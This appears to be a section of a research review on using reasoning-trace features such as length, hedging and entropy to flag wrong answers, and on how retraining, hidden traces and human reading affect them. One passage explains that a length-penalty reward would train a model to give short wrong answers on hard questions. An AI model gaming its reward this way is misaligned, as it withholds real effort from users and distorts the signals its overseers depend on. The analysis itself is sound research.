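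Such guarantees require a minimum number of examples. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) reports that 25 are too few to certify an error rate below 10% with 95% confidence, even if the accepted answers contain no errors. A model with a true error rate of 11.3% would still get 25 answers in a row right 5% of the time. The smallest sufficient number of error-free answers is

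n ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − maximum error rate)

which is 29 for a limit of 10%, 59 for 5% and 299 for 1%. If the sample contains errors, the developer needs more.

The guarantee also applies only to questions and prompts like those used for calibration. In the same study, which isn't specifically about reasoning traces, a threshold set with one prompt template accepted 67.4% of answers under another, and 20.3% of the accepted answers were wrong. Recalibrating with examples from the new template lowered the error rate to 6.7%, but also reduced the share of answers accepted to 36.0%.

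A threshold set on one test can also be too strict for another. For one model, a threshold set on MMLU accepted 28.8% of answers on ARC, another multiple-choice test, whereas one set on ARC itself accepted 69.5%. For two other models, the MMLU threshold accepted no ARC answers.

*SIEVES* (2026), a study of questions about images, chose one threshold per scoring method using 3,695 traces from a visual reasoning model, then applied each unchanged to OpenAI o3's answers on five datasets. The study's own method did better on average than a competing one at four of the five penalties for errors. It concludes that the scores transfer in many settings, but that this doesn't show that the error rate is controlled on new data.

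### Changing the thinking budget

Many developers let users limit how much a model reasons before it answers, and such a limit can disable a length-based warning. A warning set to appear at 10,000 tokens, for example, never appears if the limit is 8,000. Errors may also become more common under a lower limit. *Implicit Compression Regularization* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) found that the accuracy of two Qwen3 models on hard mathematics problems rose steadily with the maximum response length. A system can still flag traces that are cut off at the limit, but not those that the model finishes early to stay within it.

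Reasoning budgets might also affect verbalized confidence, but the evidence is weak. Hiremath and Hiremath (*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, 2026) argue that beyond a certain budget, further reasoning makes a model overconfident. They gave Llama-3.1-8B, which is not a reasoning model, 47 trick questions with budgets of 0 to about 2,048 tokens. They requested 1,368 responses, some from a larger model, but only 574 were usable.

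The reported results don't support the claim well. Calibration error fell from 0.104 with light reasoning to 0.050 with a medium budget and 0.015 with the largest, yet average confidence reportedly exceeded accuracy by more than 0.25 at every budget. These figures can't both be right if they describe the same answers, because calibration error can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy.

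### Retraining and shorter traces

An update can change trace length even if the developer doesn't intend it to. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B further in several ways, including GRPO alone, GRPO with a length penalty, and GRPO with a bonus for the shortest right answer to each question. The table gives the average response length in tokens before the slash and the percentage of right answers after it. HMMT is a harder mathematics competition than AMC.

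| Further training | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,799 / 96 | 4,934 / 93 | 7,961 / 88 | 14,606 / 29 |
| GRPO | 1,018 / 96 | 2,714 / 94 | 4,134 / 89 | 10,688 / 32 |
| GRPO with bonus | 713 / 96 | 2,208 / 95 | 3,645 / 90 | 9,239 / 34 |
| GRPO with penalty | 513 / 95 | 1,576 / 92 | 2,850 / 86 | 7,609 / 24 |

GRPO alone shortened responses to MATH-500 by 45% and barely changed accuracy. Suppose a length cut-off with an AUROC of 0.75 caught half of the errors before such an update, and one standard deviation corresponds to a doubling of length. If every trace became 45% shorter, the AUROC would stay the same, but the old cut-off would catch only 19% of the errors. In the example with 1,000 answers, warnings would fall from 203 to about 50.

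A similar trace length can also have a very different error rate after retraining. The original model averaged about 8,000 tokens on AMC and got 88% right. After training with the length penalty, it averaged about 7,600 tokens on HMMT and got 24% right. A developer who had learned from the original model that 8,000 tokens was fairly safe would be badly misled.

After training for brevity, responses to hard benchmarks were still longer than responses to easy ones, and the ratio between them grew. HMMT responses were originally about 8 times as long as GSM8K responses, and 15 times as long after training with the penalty. *DLER* (2025) found a similar difference between individual questions. When training imposed a length limit, responses were much shorter for questions that a model always solved than for questions it never solved. Some of that difference arises because responses over the limit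 counted as failures. A warning that relies on difficulty could therefore still work after training for brevity if the developer resets its threshold.

Information about individual attempts is more easily lost. In training runs with two kinds of length penalty, each at three strengths, Wang and colleagues measured the correlation between length and correctness among answers to the same question. The correlation started out negative, so shorter answers were more often right, but it moved towards zero as training continued. Once it reaches zero, choosing the shortest of several attempts no longer helps.

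A length penalty could even make short traces a bad sign. One simple reward is

reward = (1 if right, 0 if wrong) − length / maximum length

Suppose a question needs half the maximum length and the model would then succeed 20% of the time. A serious attempt earns an average of 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, while an immediate wrong answer earns almost 0. Training would favour short wrong answers on hard questions. *To Think or Not to Think* trained Qwen3 models with this reward and with its opposite, which favours long responses. It reports that the effects did not fit the usual assumption about how models should allocate tokens by difficulty.

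Training can also shift several features at once. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) examines methods that reward a model for certainty instead of correctness. Between steps 10 and 100 of training, average length fell from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049, entropy fell from 1.05 to between 0.10 and 0.21, and the density of reasoning words fell by more than half. Warnings based on any of these features would have become rarer, although the model was no better at solving problems. With GRPO, which rewarded correct answers, entropy and reasoning-word density fell only slightly.

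Nyandwi and colleagues found that reasoning training makes models express doubt more often. If the amount of hedging that triggers a warning was set before such training, the model would therefore trigger more warnings afterwards, even on answers that were no more likely to be wrong.

Sample agreement can shift too. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) studies three models trained with length penalties of different strengths. When models wrote longer outputs, their most common answer was correct more often, but their answers varied more from sample to sample. Lower agreement therefore didn't mean that the most common answer was less reliable, so a threshold on agreement would also need resetting.

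A developer who checks only accuracy after shortening a model's traces could miss other problems. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, found that shortening often made models less safe, more prone to hallucination or less robust across languages. They did not test whether the models' confidence remained calibrated.

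## What users see of a trace and how they read it

A warning system needs access to the trace features it relies on, but the largest commercial developers don't release their models' full traces. Their documentation for programmers in late 2026 describes what they return instead.

### What the providers return

OpenAI withholds the raw traces of its hosted reasoning models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, which it recommends for most reasoning tasks. Developers can request a summary, and the response includes the exact number of reasoning tokens. In a sample response in *Reasoning models*, an earlier version of OpenAI's guide, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens were reasoning. Google also hides the raw traces of its Gemini models but provides a summary on request and a count of the reasoning tokens.

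According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, no setting returns Claude's raw trace. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models return a summary by default, but newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 return an empty field unless the developer asks for the summary. Anthropic's output token count includes both the hidden trace and the visible answer, so a developer can estimate the trace's length by subtraction. If a response used 5,200 output tokens and the answer has 400, the trace had about 4,800.

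Open-weight models can show users the whole trace. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains that the gpt-oss models write their raw trace to a separate "analysis" channel, which anyone running the model can read. The table shows which of the four features a developer can measure in each case.

| | Trace length | Hesitation markers and backtracking | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
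| OpenAI's hosted models | exact count | only as far as the summary keeps them | no |
| Google's Gemini | exact count | only as far as the summary keeps them | no |
| Anthropic's Claude | estimate from total output | only as far as the summary keeps them | no |
| gpt-oss, run by the developer | yes | yes | yes |

The last column relies on Pandey and colleagues, who report that commercial services don't return log-probabilities for reasoning tokens. A service may still return them for the final reply, where entropy was the better predictor of errors in Zhao and colleagues' tests.

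Trace length is therefore the best-preserved feature when the text is hidden, but token counts are comparable only under the same settings. OpenAI lets developers choose how much effort a model puts into reasoning, and a "pro" mode adds up the tokens from more extensive work. Both OpenAI and Anthropic report when a response stopped at its token limit, so a system can treat truncated traces separately. Claude can also skip reasoning on a simple request. The response then contains no reasoning block, which is a crude signal of length even without visible text.

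These details apply to developers who call the models from their own programs. Someone using a chat app sees only what its maker chooses to display. They can time the wait before the answer starts, but that depends on server speed and load as well as trace length.

### Words chosen by a summariser

The table compares the average AUROC for Pandey and colleagues' four models with full traces and their three with summaries.

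| Score | Full traces | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge-to-verify ratio | 0.767 | 0.729 |
| Trace length | 0.674 | 0.726 |
| Ratio plus stated confidence | 0.798 | 0.778 |
| Length plus stated confidence | 0.766 | 0.788 |

The ratio predicts wrong answers clearly better than length does on full traces, but only slightly better on summaries. The two groups contain different models, however, so the table doesn't show what happens when a provider replaces a given trace with its summary. A controlled test would score the same traces before and after summarising.

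The ratio's average is lower on summaries because of one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Across the three benchmarks, the ratio averaged 0.663 for Gemini, compared with 0.762 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.761 for Grok 4.1 Fast, which are both close to the average for full traces. A good summary can evidently keep much of the information in the hedging words.

The program found no hedging in 53.3% of Claude's summaries, compared with only 0.9% of Gemini's. Pandey and colleagues explain that Gemini's summaries were too compressed to contain many phrases from the word lists, so the ratio stayed nearly constant.

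The cut-offs for the word lists probably contributed. To count as hedging, a phrase had to be closer to the hedging seeds than to the checking seeds by 0.15 or 0.20 for the models with full traces, 0.10 for Grok, 0.08 for Claude and 0.05 for Gemini. Such a small margin could have let ordinary phrases into Gemini's list, which would explain why nearly every Gemini summary contained a phrase from it. The gap between 0.9% and 53.3% is therefore not evidence that Gemini was less sure of its answers than Claude.

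A summary also reflects the word choices of its writer, which at Anthropic is a different model from the one that did the reasoning. For the invented trace that first put the sum of 1 to 20 at 420 and then corrected it to 210, a summariser might write, "I grouped the numbers into ten pairs of 21 and confirmed the total with the formula." That summary is accurate but leaves out the correction.

Summaries can also contain hedging unrelated to the answer. OpenAI's guide gives a sample summary for a question about the capital of France. The summary describes the question as straightforward, then adds that "it might be nice" to include a hint of the city's charm. A word list that includes "might" would count this as doubt.

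In Claude Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models, the first few lines of a summary are more detailed than the rest, so a word count gives extra weight to the start of the trace. A provider could also change its summariser without changing the reasoning model, and a hedging threshold would then need resetting.

The higher AUROC of length on summaries comes mostly from BBH, where it averaged 0.72, compared with 0.59 for full traces. Pandey and colleagues' method works on the text a model returns, so length here is presumably the length of the summary. Summarising may shorten routine work more than it shortens a difficult search, which would make summary length a better guide to difficulty than trace length. With only three models, the gap could also come from other differences between the models.

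### Judging answers with and without a trace

People may not be able to use a trace to spot wrong answers even when a program can. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites Steyvers and colleagues (2025) as finding that people overestimate the accuracy of language models when they see the models' default explanations. Palod and colleagues ran a similar experiment with reasoning traces.

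Palod and colleagues recruited high-school graduates online and showed each of them eight problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from a demanding Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. DeepSeek-R1 had answered four of the problems correctly and four incorrectly. Participants judged whether each answer was right, and earned a fixed three dollars plus 25 cents for each correct judgement.

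The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only the answer, one also saw DeepSeek-R1's full trace, and one saw a summary of the trace by GPT-4o-mini. The fourth group saw an explanation arguing for the answer, and the fifth saw one giving arguments on both sides. A different model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote both kinds of explanation afterwards. The table gives the percentage of right and wrong answers that each group accepted, and the percentage of all judgements that were correct.

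| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4 | 54.2 | 53.8 |
| Full trace | 75.0 | 54.0 | 60.4 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0 | 51.0 | 56.2 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0 | 58.0 | 58.3 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 | 60.4 |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw the trace accepted more right answers than those who saw only the answer, but practically the same share of wrong ones. Of the answers they accepted, 41.9% were wrong, compared with 47.3% in the answer-only group. Only the one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers, and only by about four percentage points. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that traces make people more likely to accept an answer whether or not it is right.

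The differences are also uncertain, and the results are consistent with either a useful benefit from reading the trace or none. If every judgement were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the trace's effect on the share of correct judgements would be about −3 to +16 percentage points. The true interval is wider because each person judged eight answers.

The trace seemed to help most when people couldn't check the answer themselves. Among participants who said they did not know how to solve a problem, 58.9% of judgements were correct with the trace and 46.7% without any explanation. Among those who said they knew the answer at once, 63.6% were correct with the trace and 80.0% without any explanation. Both subgroups are small, and the second is especially small because the researchers chose problems that few participants could solve.

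### Care or trouble?

A reader could take a long trace as a sign that the model was careful or that it was struggling. In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the full trace accepted 64.5% of answers, compared with 58.5% for people who saw the summary. That fits the idea that readers find length reassuring, but the study did not compare longer traces with shorter ones. A summary also removes detail, hesitation and reversals, so length may not be the reason for the difference.

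Helpfulness ratings suggest that users can read the same kind of text as a reason to accept an answer or to reject it. In 56.5% of cases, participants said the trace helped them understand how the model had reached its answer, and they accepted 86.7% of those answers. They accepted only 35.6% when they found the trace unhelpful.

Readers reacted strongly to the difference between traces, but these impressions were only loosely related to whether the answer was right. The published percentages imply that about 45% of answers with traces rated "helpful" were wrong, compared with about 56% of those with traces rated "unhelpful". As a predictor of wrong answers, an "unhelpful" rating would have an AUROC of about 0.56.

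*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested how flawed reasoning affects trust by showing people chains of reasoning, some with errors inserted. People who agreed with the model's verdict and trusted it more were less likely to notice the errors. The study infers that trust mainly reflected agreement with the verdict rather than the quality of the reasoning. People also often missed errors of omission, perhaps because readers fill in missing steps themselves. Summaries omit a lot by design, so this weakness may matter more for them than for full traces.

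Users also find raw traces hard to read. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) describes four user studies, each with a different kind of text. Participants rated DeepSeek-R1's raw traces as less interpretable than summaries, explanations written afterwards, or algorithm-generated traces known to be correct, and reported more mental effort and frustration when reading them.

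Many participants in Palod and colleagues' experiment probably skimmed. The researchers expected a session to last about 20 minutes, which leaves at most two and a half minutes per problem, enough to read about 600 words at an ordinary pace. In Zhai and colleagues' tests, the longest tenth of DeepSeek-R1's traces averaged 4,525 words. A reader who skims may notice that a trace is long and full of "wait" without finding out whether later steps resolved the hesitation.

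Better presentation might help users read traces. *ReTrace* (2025) turns traces into interactive visualisations. Participants in its study had to find the step where the model became confident, estimate how much of the reasoning was checking, point out redundant steps, and judge whether the final answer was right. These tasks could show whether readers notice the features that predict errors, which a trust rating can't.

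### A computed warning or the raw text

Palod and colleagues did not show any group a computed warning, but their results allow a rough comparison. In Zhai and colleagues' mathematics tests, trace length had an AUROC of about 0.69 for DeepSeek-R1. Under the bell-curve model, we can use that figure to estimate how many wrong answers a length warning would catch if it raised as many false alarms as the readers did. The table counts each answer the readers rejected as a warning.

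| Readers saw | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers rejected | Wrong answers flagged by length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Summary | 34% | 49% | 61% |
| Full trace | 25% | 46% | 51% |

The warning does much better than people who saw only the answer, and somewhat better than people who read a summary. Its advantage over people who read the full trace is small and depends on the assumed AUROC. If length had an AUROC of only 0.60 on these exam problems, the warning would flag 38% of the wrong answers in the last row, fewer than the readers rejected, but it would still flag 54% in the first row. A warning based on a token count therefore looks most promising for closed models, whose users can't read the full trace.

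This comparison assumes that people would follow the warning exactly, which they may not. Palod and colleagues cite a study by Zhang and colleagues (2020), in which showing a system's confidence brought people's trust closer to its accuracy but did not improve their decisions. They also cite Bo and colleagues (2025), who tested several ways of discouraging people from relying too much on language models. People relied on the models less, but became no better at judging when to rely on them. People might also learn to ignore warnings that are often false.

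A warning might work better if it gave people something to check. Kim and colleagues (2025) found that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, whereas sources and visible inconsistencies reduced reliance on wrong ones. Arguments for and against an answer also give people something to check, and in Palod and colleagues' experiment, the group that saw them accepted the fewest wrong answers. A token count can indicate which answer to doubt but not why, so it may be more useful for deciding when to show the opposing argument than as a warning by itself.
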